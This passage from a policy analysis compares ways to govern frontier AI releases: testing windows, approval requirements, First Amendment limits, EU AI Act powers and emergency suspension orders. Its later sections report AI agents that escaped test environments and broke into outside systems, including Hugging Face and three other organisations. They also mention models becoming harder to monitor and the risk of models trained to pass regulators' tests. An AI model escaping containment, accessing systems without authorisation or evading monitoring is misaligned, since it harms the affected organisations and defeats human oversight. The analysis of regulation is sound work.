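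The second premise depends on the law's details, because a finding can affect the developer through its reputation, lawsuits or other government powers. A finding can affect the developer's reputation only if customers and investors learn of it. OpenAI's plan would make findings public, while Warner's bill would not. In a lawsuit, a written warning from before the release could help an injured person show that the developer knew about a danger, but only if the court could see the warning, and guidance from the NSA might well be classified. OpenAI opposes blanket protection from liability, but Khan notes that it doesn't propose a standard of care for courts to apply.

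Warner's bill would therefore work mainly through other government powers. An agency could decide not to buy the model, or a regulator with post-market powers could act on the day of release instead of starting an investigation from nothing. Developers would then have a reason to follow the NSA's voluntary guidance, but only if they believe another part of the government will use the information from testing.

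A finding in the last days of the window may come too late for anything but a quick fix. A developer may also expect to lose more by falling behind a competitor than by ignoring a warning. Liability is an especially weak deterrent against the worst disasters because a company can't pay more than it owns.

Critics conclude that a testing window without consequences doesn't bind developers. Khan considers OpenAI's "mandatory" evaluation close to advisory, since an evaluator that can't withhold permission is in practice a government red team with a disclosure rule. In Khan's view, combining disclosure with liability is workable for most risks but not for catastrophic ones, because a lawsuit can't undo a biological attack. A commentator quoted in *OpenAI offers a new policy blueprint* also found it unclear what should happen if an evaluation suggests that a model is too dangerous to release.

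Supporters can reply that the window requires developers to provide access, which Britain nearly lost under a voluntary system. It also gives others time to prepare, including software companies that need to patch flaws before attackers can use the model to find them. And lawmakers have good reason not to let every test result block a release. Khan points out that no agreed methods exist for measuring loss of control or AI's ability to speed up its own development, two of the main risks that OpenAI wants CAISI to assess.

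The reply is convincing for problems that developers are willing to fix or that others can defend against. Warner's bill would handle these problems better if the developer had to respond in writing to the NSA's guidance before release and the NSA had to publish an unclassified summary. But the reply fails when a developer disagrees with the testers about a catastrophic risk and releases the model anyway, because neither American proposal would let the testers stop it. The Commons committee lists the lack of power to stop a model and the lack of access as separate gaps, and a legislature worried mainly about catastrophe would need to fill both.

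## Approval as a condition of release

An approval requirement lets a public body stop a release by withholding consent, a power missing from both Warner's bill and OpenAI's plan. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think approval is sound policy and look at three points where a government could require it: before a developer trains a model, publishes its weights, or sells access through an API.

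### When silence stops a release

Approval usually changes both the default and the burden of proof. The default is what happens if the regulator hasn't finished. If a developer plans to release a model on 1 July and government testers are still working that day, Warner's bill lets the developer go ahead, whereas an approval rule makes it wait, however long that takes.

The burden of proof matters when test results are unclear. Suppose that, after testing, the regulator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a model would give real help to someone building a biological weapon. The developer can release the model if the regulator has to show that it is probably dangerous, but not if the developer has to show that it is safe.

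Lawmakers can soften an approval requirement with deemed consent, under which a model counts as approved if the regulator does not respond by a deadline. The regulator can still refuse before then, but if it is overloaded, some models will be released unexamined.

Approval rules can also let the regulator attach conditions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes "release gate regulation", under which a regulator that isn't satisfied with the tests can ask for more tests, stronger safeguards, or further training on different data. Conditions suit closed models, because the developer can restrict a risky ability to vetted customers, but they are nearly useless for open-weight models, because nobody can enforce them on a downloaded copy. Belfield would eventually have regulators approve large training runs too, as they already approve rocket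 launches and some high-risk biology experiments. Developers that refused oversight would lose access to large numbers of advanced chips.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S.2938) on 29 September 2025. It looks like an approval law because it prohibits anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without taking part in a federal testing programme. The text doesn't quite require developers to submit their models for testing before putting them on the market, although Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that it would.

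The bill covers systems whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations. The Energy Secretary could propose another definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution, so the threshold could easily become outdated. Deploying a system means giving anyone outside the developer access to it, so a trial with one customer counts, as does publishing the weights. Internal use doesn't count, but the duty to take part in the programme starts when a developer takes steps to begin a training run, so the Energy Department could demand information about a commercial model that only the company's staff were using.

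The department would have 90 days after enactment to set up the programme. It would offer classified tests, with red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers and, where feasible, independent assessors. The tests would estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", such as loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, threats to infrastructure, and systems deceiving the people in charge of them. These incidents also include serious damage to civil liberties, competition and the labour market, which testers can hardly measure before anyone outside the company has used the model.

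The developer would have to hand over, on request, whatever the programme needed, potentially including the code, training data and weights. It would receive a formal report on the risks. But the bill sets no pass mark, and the Energy Secretary never has to consent. A developer that had joined the programme and supplied the material could release its model despite a bad report, or before the report arrived.

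Even so, the Secretary could probably turn this into an approval system without new legislation. The bill doesn't define participation, so the department could decide that a developer hasn't participated until testing is over. The Secretary could also keep asking for more material, and each outstanding request would block release. Developers would have no way to appeal and would face fines of at least $1 million a day, ten times the minimum in Warner's bill. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) called the bill a de facto regulatory scheme that would certainly grow into active regulation, and noted that it came with no new funding.

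The sponsors seem to have wanted the programme to lead to something permanent. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would send Congress a plan for federal oversight, updated every year, with recommendations on certification, licensing, monitoring of AI hardware and whether to create a new agency. The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, up to nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill doesn't end the deployment ban at the same time, which could leave developers legally required to join a programme that no longer existed. Like Warner's bill, S.2938 lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

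### The review step in S.5616

An earlier bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S.5616), contained a real power to refuse approval. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced it on 19 December 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Before deploying a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a developer would have had to run an evaluation designed by the office and submit the results with a written notice. The evaluation would have covered only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, measured against what a person could do without such a model. This is a sensible standard because a model that only repeats what is in a textbook adds little danger.

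The office could then review the results, and had 90 days from accepting the notice to finish. If it found the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security, it could prohibit deployment but had to explain why. The developer could ask for a second review and appeal to the Commerce Secretary, each of which could take up to 90 days. A developer that tried both in turn could have waited about nine months from its first notice. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model faced up to ten years in prison.

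Despite these penalties, a developer could release a model under S.5616 without a government decision. The bill didn't expressly require developers to wait during the review, although the Commerce Secretary could have set timelines by regulation. Without a waiting period, a developer could have published its model's weights on day 10, and a prohibition on day 90 would not have removed the copies people had already downloaded.

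### China's filing system

China already runs a system that comes close to approval in practice. Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* explains that the requirement covers companies selling API access as well as those with their own chatbot, and that fine-tuned models need a filing too. Generative products need a separate algorithm filing, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

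The assessment follows a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The published draft, TC260's *Cybersecurity Technology*, set requirements for training data, the model itself and the provider's safety measures, and had companies carry out the assessment themselves. The standard is formally a recommendation, but the compliance website Tech Jack Solutions considers it obligatory in practice because the regulator relies on it.

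The same website gives the most specific account of the process, but it is a weak source. The company prepares more than 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything. Provincial officials review the filing first, then national officials do. Tech Jack Solutions puts the total time at three to six months.

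Companies had completed 1,245 filings by 31 October 2026, including 133 in September and October, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Apps that only call a filed model have a lighter duty to register locally, and 224 did so in those two months.

Officials are therefore clearing more than two services a day, which suggests that they mostly check documents and answers to set questions. A state can evidently run preclearance on a large scale if it standardises the tests. The Chinese system is much weaker evidence that approval catches dangerous capabilities, because many of the 31 risks concern a chatbot's output, such as forbidden political content, discrimination or infringement of other people's rights. The duty applies to public services, so it doesn't cover a model that only its developer's staff use.

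### The argument for approval

The argument for requiring approval assumes that developers gain more from an early release than society does but bear only part of the losses from any disaster, that some disasters can't be undone, that tests can reveal the danger in advance, and that a public body can understand the results well enough to decide. Each of these claims can be disputed.

A rule has to work for the least careful company, even though developers already have reasons to be careful. They can lose customers and lawsuits, and Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 to vetted users without any law requiring it. But a developer gains little by waiting if its rival launches next week. Requiring approval helps the cautious company because the rival has to wait too. According to the law professor Nita Farahany's summary of his argument, Ho suspects that some calls for regulation protect profitable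 business models rather than the public. Restrictions on open weights, for example, benefit companies that sell closed models. That is a good reason to check who would benefit from a particular rule, but it doesn't show that developers' own incentives are good enough.

The claim about irreversible harm is the strongest, but it applies only to some releases. The clearest case is the release of open weights, because developers then lose control of the model, as Khawam emphasises in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment where the consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse. For harms that happen often and spread quickly, it prioritises a prompt response. By that standard, a closed chatbot that gives bad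 tax advice would not need approval before release, because its developer can correct it quickly.

A short-lived US Commerce Department rule required licences for some model weights but exempted published ones, because the department thought the benefits of openness outweighed the risks, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*. National approval can't stop a foreign release. The Chinese company Moonshot AI, for example, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, according to Stout (2026) in *Open Models, Closed Minds*. If an equally dangerous model is already online, refusing to approve a domestic one prevents little harm.

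Whether the tests are informative enough depends on what the law requires them to prove. Finding a dangerous ability shows that the model has it, but finding none may only mean that the testers did poor elicitation. Testers can report that uncertainty in a testing window, whereas an approval body has to decide whether to allow the release. If it requires proof of safety, it may have to refuse every applicant. When California was considering a safety bill in 2024, Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* noted that there was no reliable way to stop users getting around a model's safeguards. S.5616's standard of sufficient mitigation is more workable, though someone still has to decide how much mitigation is sufficient.

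Many governments would struggle to make that decision. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found most weaker at technical evaluation and verification than at setting up institutions. Fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for controlling how developers deploy models. S.5616 would have authorised $50 million for its office and let it hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil-service rules.

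A regulator can save effort by checking the developer's evidence and repeating only the most important tests, but unsure officials will still be tempted to wait. People will blame an official who approves a model that causes a disaster, while few will notice if a useful model arrives six months late. Under full approval, a delay blocks release just as a refusal would.

Given these objections, the case for requiring approval of every frontier model is poor, but there is a reasonable case for requiring it when there is evidence that a model could help cause mass casualties, especially if the developer plans to publish the weights.

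### Drugs and aircraft

Mark and Scher compare AI approval with three American systems. The Food and Drug Administration follows a drug through preclinical research, human trials, review, and monitoring after it goes on sale. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and, separately, its manufacture. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses both the construction and the operation of a reactor.

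These systems show that governments can make companies demonstrate safety before selling a complicated product. An AI regulator could likewise follow development from an early stage, so that it faces fewer surprises at the end. A staged release could work like a clinical trial, with a few vetted users trying the model under supervision before the regulator decides whether to allow wider release. The aircraft system suits software in one respect, because copies of a model's weights are identical and a regulator would have to examine them only once.

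The comparison with drugs and aircraft helps much less when the regulator has to define "safe". A drug company seeks approval to treat a particular disease and can count how many patients recover in a trial. A frontier model has no single use, and some of its worst risks come from people trying to make it cause harm. Aircraft engineers understand why wings fail and have decades of accident records, while researchers still can't explain most of what happens inside a large model.

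AI models also change faster than drugs. An approved drug remains the same molecule for years, but developers keep changing a model's tools and filters, and Anthropic released the successor to Fable 5 after 12 weeks. If reviews were as slow as the FDA's, models would often be out of date by the time they were approved.

In one respect, though, AI needs stricter approval before release than drugs do, because a manufacturer can recall a drug but nobody can recall published weights. According to Farahany's summary, Ho would copy a different part of the FDA's system, its reports of harm after sale, because they record real events rather than guesses about theoretical ones. This makes sense for frequent, limited harms, but not for a catastrophe, where the first report would come too late.

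### Would the First Amendment allow it?

An American approval law would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. One question for the courts is whether a model's weights are speech.

The best-known case began in the 1990s, when the State Department refused Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, a licence to publish an encryption program. A panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that his source code was speech, because cryptographers use code to express ideas to each other. It expressly left open the status of object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled. The opinion is therefore not formally a precedent, but other courts have followed much of its reasoning.

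Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights resemble object code. They are billions of numbers that instruct a machine, and even an expert can't read an idea in them. People can learn something about a model from its weights, just as they can learn something about padlocks from a padlock, but that doesn't make either one speech. Mark and Scher also think that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, though it probably does protect the human-written algorithms used in training.

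Other arguments focus on what the model produces. One Lawfare article treats language models as "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold 2026) argues that AI output is speech rather than conduct. Lawfare's 2024 article on the California bill argues instead that output is generally nobody's expression, since developers design these systems to say almost anything. On that view, models are tools for expression, which get weaker protection.

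Requiring approval makes the dispute about users' rights harder to avoid. Rozenshtein accepts that people may have a right to use a model, but points out that most don't need the weights because they can use it in the cloud. That answers an objection to restricting open weights, but not an objection to a rule that also blocks cloud access until the government consents.

If a court finds protected speech, it will ask whether the licence is a prior restraint, which stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume that direct bans on publication are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing secret documents about the Vietnam War because the government hadn't met the heavy burden of justifying a ban.

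Mark and Scher expect courts to treat approval more leniently, as an administrative restraint. Such a system can survive a legal challenge if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and if the government must justify any refusal. A court might not require all these safeguards for a rule that applies regardless of what the speech is about. But a test for bioweapon instructions is hard to separate from content, so the government might also have to show that it has a compelling interest and that the rule is narrowly tailored. Mark and Scher think it could do so for biological weapons. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills, without requiring proof of an imminent attack. Mark and Scher expect judges to be more sceptical about loss of control, which may seem too abstract.

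By these standards, S.5616 was fairly well designed. It limited the grounds for refusal, set deadlines, and required the office to explain its decision and find that the risk was insufficiently mitigated. The bill provided for appeal only to the Commerce Secretary, though general administrative law would probably have let a developer go to court afterwards. A judge might still doubt that 90 days is prompt when the developer's next model is due in 12 weeks. S.2938 would fall well short of these standards if the Energy Department used it to withhold consent, because it has no standard for refusal, no deadline and no appeal.

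The safeguards also undercut part of the reason for wanting approval. Supporters want a release to stay blocked until the regulator responds, and they want the developer to prove safety. But courts that see the approval requirement as a speech restriction want a quick decision and put the burden of proof on the government. The easiest version to defend is probably one that treats a release as approved if the regulator misses a short deadline and requires the government to justify any refusal.

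Commentators disagree about how strict the courts will be. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open weights. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* argues from the justices' early remarks on AI that free-speech law is unlikely to stop even burdensome rules. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. This is good advice, because a licensing law can't protect the public if a court strikes it down.

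### Approval as political leverage

Some opponents worry less about officials being too cautious than about officials using approval to extract concessions. A developer with a finished model loses money while it waits, so an official could pressure it without refusing its application. The official could leave the application unanswered and mention that the chatbot is unfair to the president, or that the company's terms for military customers are unhelpful. If the company gave in, there would be no refusal for a court to review.

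Mark and Scher's example of real censorship is DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that declines to criticise the Communist Party or discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. They distinguish this from a safety test for bioweapon instructions. The distinction is sound, but an official with unlimited power to delay a release could ignore it.

Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that the US government's power to punish AI companies already has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk. Supporters of an approval statute can also cite this lack of limits. Without such a statute, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and had OpenAI limit the first release of GPT-5.6, which Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes as de facto licensing under an unpublished framework.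 A statute could replace that framework with public criteria, deadlines, written reasons and access to a judge. Under S.5616, for example, the office could have prohibited a model only for five kinds of security risk, so it could not lawfully have prohibited one for its politics.

Public criteria would make politically motivated refusals much harder to defend. They would do less about private pressure, because a company that needs another approval in three months has good reason not to sue over this one. A court order may not end the dispute either. *The Once and Future Fable 5* (2026) predicts that the government will override, work around or ignore AI rulings it finds sufficiently unacceptable. Deemed consent offers better protection than an appeal because the official gains nothing by staying silent. A law could also require the regulator to publish every condition it asks for. Without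 deemed consent or a publication requirement, an approval law would probably leave developers more exposed to political pressure than they are now, since every release would need an official's signature.

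## Powers over models already on the market

A legislature that leaves release decisions to developers can still let a regulator investigate a model afterwards and take it off the market. The European Commission has been able to use such powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. In the United States, a House bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model in an emergency. California, New York and Illinois also have frontier AI laws, but these mostly require developers to publish and report information.

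### How the EU's powers escalate

The AI Office usually starts by talking to the developer. The European Commission describes these informal compliance dialogues as its first choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where they aren't enough.

The mildest formal power is the information request, described on the European Commission's *Article 91* page. The Commission can demand the documents the AI Act already requires a developer to keep, plus anything else it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. In each request, it must state the legal basis, the purpose, the deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The Act sets no standard deadline for replies.

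The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office run its own tests on a model on either of two grounds. The office can check whether the developer is complying with the Act, but only if the answers to its information requests were insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks without first requesting information, but only for models in the systemic-risk class, and particularly when the scientific panel, a group of independent experts, has raised an alert.

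On either ground, the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it doesn't need the Board's agreement. The Board has no deadline for replying. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Board met on 18 November and expects to meet next in early March. Waiting for a regular meeting could therefore delay the Office by more than three months. Article 92 doesn't require a meeting, so consulting in writing would presumably be enough.

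The European Commission can then require changes under *Article 93*, which lets it ask a developer to comply with certain duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The power to demand compliance covers the duties for general-purpose models in Articles 53 and 54, but not the special duties for systemic-risk models in Article 55. To order a developer to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission needs an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern". To order a withdrawal, it needs only to consider the step necessary and appropriate. Read literally, *Article 93* lets the Commission take a model off the market without testing it, but requires an evaluation before the Commission can order a better filter. A court would probably expect the Commission to explain why a milder measure than withdrawal wouldn't be enough.

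A developer can also offer to fix the problem. The Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter, which is likely to be quicker than a contested withdrawal.

A developer that refuses a "request" under Article 93 can be fined. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with €20 billion in turnover would risk up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to breaking the Act's rules, withholding information, denying access and ignoring a requested measure. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent for withholding information or access, but Article 101 contains no such tier. Article 101 mentions periodic penalties in passing but expressly authorises only fines, so it's unclear whether the Commission could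 penalise a developer for each day it kept a model on sale.

### What the Commission can ask to see

Article 92 mentions access through an API and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, specifies that the Commission can ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with it. It can also ask for every level of access the developer gives its own employees.

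The Commission's power of access goes well beyond ordinary API access and includes what evaluators call white-box access. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission couldn't demand a model's weights just to check whether a chatbot refuses a particular question.

To get access, the Commission adopts a decision that lists the tools and components it needs, the conditions, and the deadline. It can also set minimum speeds, since a developer could otherwise comply with an interface too slow for testers to finish. The developer must not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of the testers' activity, so that the company can't learn which prompts the regulator uses and train its next model to pass.

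The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with the developer or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible, but it may make eligible experts harder to find. Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, and companies such as Anthropic already use outside testers before release.

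### Can Article 92 reach an unreleased model?

Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 refers only to "the general-purpose AI model concerned" and does not specify whether an evaluation can take place before release.

The Act's definitions suggest that these powers cover only models already on the market. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 91* page defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market, and the Act's exclusion of research and prototyping supports the same reading. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, calls the Act "product legislation" and sees no consensus on how the powers apply to models still in testing.

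The Commission told Soares that developers' duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. The duty to notify under Article 52 supports this view, since a developer may have to give notice months before release. It would be strange if developers had to tell the Commission about a dangerous model but the Commission couldn't examine it. The definition of systemic risk reproduced in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* also includes "reasonably foreseeable" harm, so no harm needs to have occurred yet.

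The implementing regulation also helps the Commission's case, because it lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. These measures include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market", wording that best fits an unreleased model. The power works much like an emergency order, but the Commission must first find that the developer appears to have broken the Act. A developer would probably challenge such an order, arguing that Articles 92, 93 and 101 don't mention interim measures and that an implementing regulation can't create a power the Act lacks.

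Article 92 probably covers a model that a developer has notified and intends to sell in the EU. The case is much weaker for a model built only for internal research. Article 92 doesn't create a testing window even for models intended for sale, because the developer doesn't have to wait for the result before releasing the model. But the AI Office could create something similar for a few worrying models by demanding access soon after the developer gives notice.

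### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission sent the first formal requests to more than 30 providers on 24 August, according to the title of an Agence Europe report that Soares links to. It asked developers how they protect their models from security threats, allow independent testing and monitor models after release. The AI Office called the document a "Simple request for information" and asked developers of systemic-risk models extra questions, according to Mätzler. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission also sent many requests about copyright.

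The Commission hardened its tone after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their house in order, and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By about 9 October it had demanded information about the attacks from OpenAI and Anthropic (dpa-AFX, 2026, *KI-Angriffe*).

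Those requests concerned OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office sent them because it considered the companies' voluntarily provided documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews story. Uuk reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

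Both incidents happened during testing, so the dispute over unreleased models is central to the Act's first serious case. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the Act covers a model that escapes a test environment. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches.

On 6 December the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories call on the Commission to go further, with evaluations, market removal and fines.

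Four months is early to judge. For comparison, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X within months of the EU's Digital Services Act's duties taking effect for the largest platforms, but its early cases under that law produced no fines in the first year, according to Christoph. That pace may be tolerable for a dispute about deceptive interface design, but it would be too slow for a model that is hacking into hospital computer systems.

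The AI Office also has few people for this work. In July it had 145 staff, including 34 on its compliance team and 38 on its safety team (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has proposed adding 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. That seems right, since two or three full evaluations at once could occupy most of the safety team. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

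Politics may also slow enforcement. After the EU fined Google €890 million under another digital law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate. Forcing an American company to withdraw its best model would provoke him much more.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, in the U.S. House of Representatives. Its July text would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could act against development and internal use as well as deployment, so the bill avoids the EU's uncertainty about unreleased models. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting fine-tuning.

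A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model doing one of several listed things, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The definition excludes help that people could find elsewhere and falls in share prices.

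The word "imminent" is a weaker requirement than it seems. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the disaster itself need not be close. The Secretary could argue that the risk exists as soon as a model has a dangerous ability and weak safeguards, even if nobody is planning an attack. The text allows this reading, though a court might not accept it.

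The Secretary would first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary view. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the Secretary issued the order, unless the Secretary explained in writing why there was no time. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and would last up to 45 days.

The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. The provisional order would end seven days after the decision or on day 45, whichever came first. A developer that applied on the first day could therefore limit the order to about 37 days, while one that waited until day 10 could face the full 45. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence and share the information behind the order.

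To keep the restrictions in place, the Secretary would have to issue a final order before the provisional one ended. The final order would require a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, with a technical assessment if the department had published suitable methods. It would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it any number of times, but only with a new finding based on the facts at the time. The developer could apply at any time to have the order lifted and would get an answer within 14 days.

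A developer ordinarily couldn't challenge a provisional order in court until a final one replaced it, although it could argue that the emergency power is unconstitutional. After a final order, it could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a timetable within ten days. The court could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would stay in force in the meantime unless the court suspended it. The delay before court review may be the bill's weakest point. If judges treat releasing a model as speech, they are unlikely to accept up to 45 days of suspension without ordinary review.

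Breaking an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who broke one wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. An order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. EU law has no equally explicit rule. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a company facing restrictions in Europe could say it had shut the model down and switched to another one.

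The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason. This would make it harder for the government to use export controls as it did against Anthropic in June 2026. But the clause applies only when catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the grounds, so an official who gave a different reason, such as espionage or the security of military supplies, might avoid it.

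The FRONTIER Act's emergency section gives the Secretary no power to examine the model, so the evidence would have to come from other sources, such as developers' mandatory incident reports or licensed private verifiers, who would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. The EU has strong access powers, but its process for restricting a model is slow and untested. A law that combined the EU's access rules with the FRONTIER Act's deadlines would be better than either.

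American lawmakers have also proposed an AI kill switch in the AI Kill Switch Act. Soares describes it as a requirement that developers be able to suspend or shut down a model when it poses severe risks. This would complement an emergency order, which is useless if the developer can't carry it out. But even a developer with such a switch may struggle to stop thousands of agents that have already copied files or opened accounts elsewhere.

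### California, New York and Illinois

State laws give officials much less power to stop a dangerous model. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act is similar but generally allows 72 hours for incident reports. Neither law gives officials a right to run a model, so a California official who doubted a developer's test results would have to rely on documents or persuade the company to cooperate.

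Illinois's SB 315 belongs to the same group. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, lists all three as closely related state laws that the bill would target. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers about transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. An audit can give the auditor access to a model, but it doesn't give that access to a state official deciding whether the public should keep using it.

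State reports could still help regulators elsewhere, since a report filed with California within 24 hours could reach federal or EU regulators long before they finished their own inquiries. If Congress displaced state reporting laws, it would need to make sure federal reports came at least as fast.

### The case for waiting until release

The best argument for acting only after release is that regulators get better evidence. A few dozen testers working for three weeks have to guess what people will do with a model. After release, millions of people use it with real tools and try to get around its safeguards, and the regulator can examine what happened. The EU's implementing regulation provides for information in near real time through an API. A regulator that restricts a model after a documented attack also has a stronger case in court than one that relies on a benchmark score.

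Acting after release also avoids a queue of models waiting for government testers. The AI Office can ignore 30 unremarkable releases and focus on one that worries it.

Post-market powers also intrude on fewer companies. Warner's bill would give the NSA the weights of every covered model before release. The Commission, by contrast, has to justify each demand for access and may never ask most developers for their weights. Because the model is already on the market, officials would also have no pending application to use as leverage over the developer.

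These are good reasons to want post-market powers, but a government that relies on those powers alone has to assume that somebody will notice the harm while there is still time to limit it. The record in 2026 casts doubt on that assumption. In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to send the report that the AI Act required.

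The Hugging Face break-in is a less clear example. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU learned of it from a company blog post, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). But according to the headline of a Euractiv story, OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. Both can be true if the notice came after the post, and in either case regulators depended on the company to tell them.

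The AI Office has tried to widen its sources of information with a public complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other developers' models. These should help it learn about harms that have an obvious victim, but they will do much less to reveal someone using a model to plan a biological attack, because nobody outside the conversation knows about it until the attack happens.

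### From first alert to restriction

Even when someone notices a problem in time, the procedure takes time. Suppose a developer releases a closed model in the EU on 1 March. On 15 March a hospital's security team traces a break-in to an agent built on the model and tells the AI Office. The developer cooperates but says its safeguards are adequate. The law sets few of the deadlines, so most of the durations in this example are assumptions.

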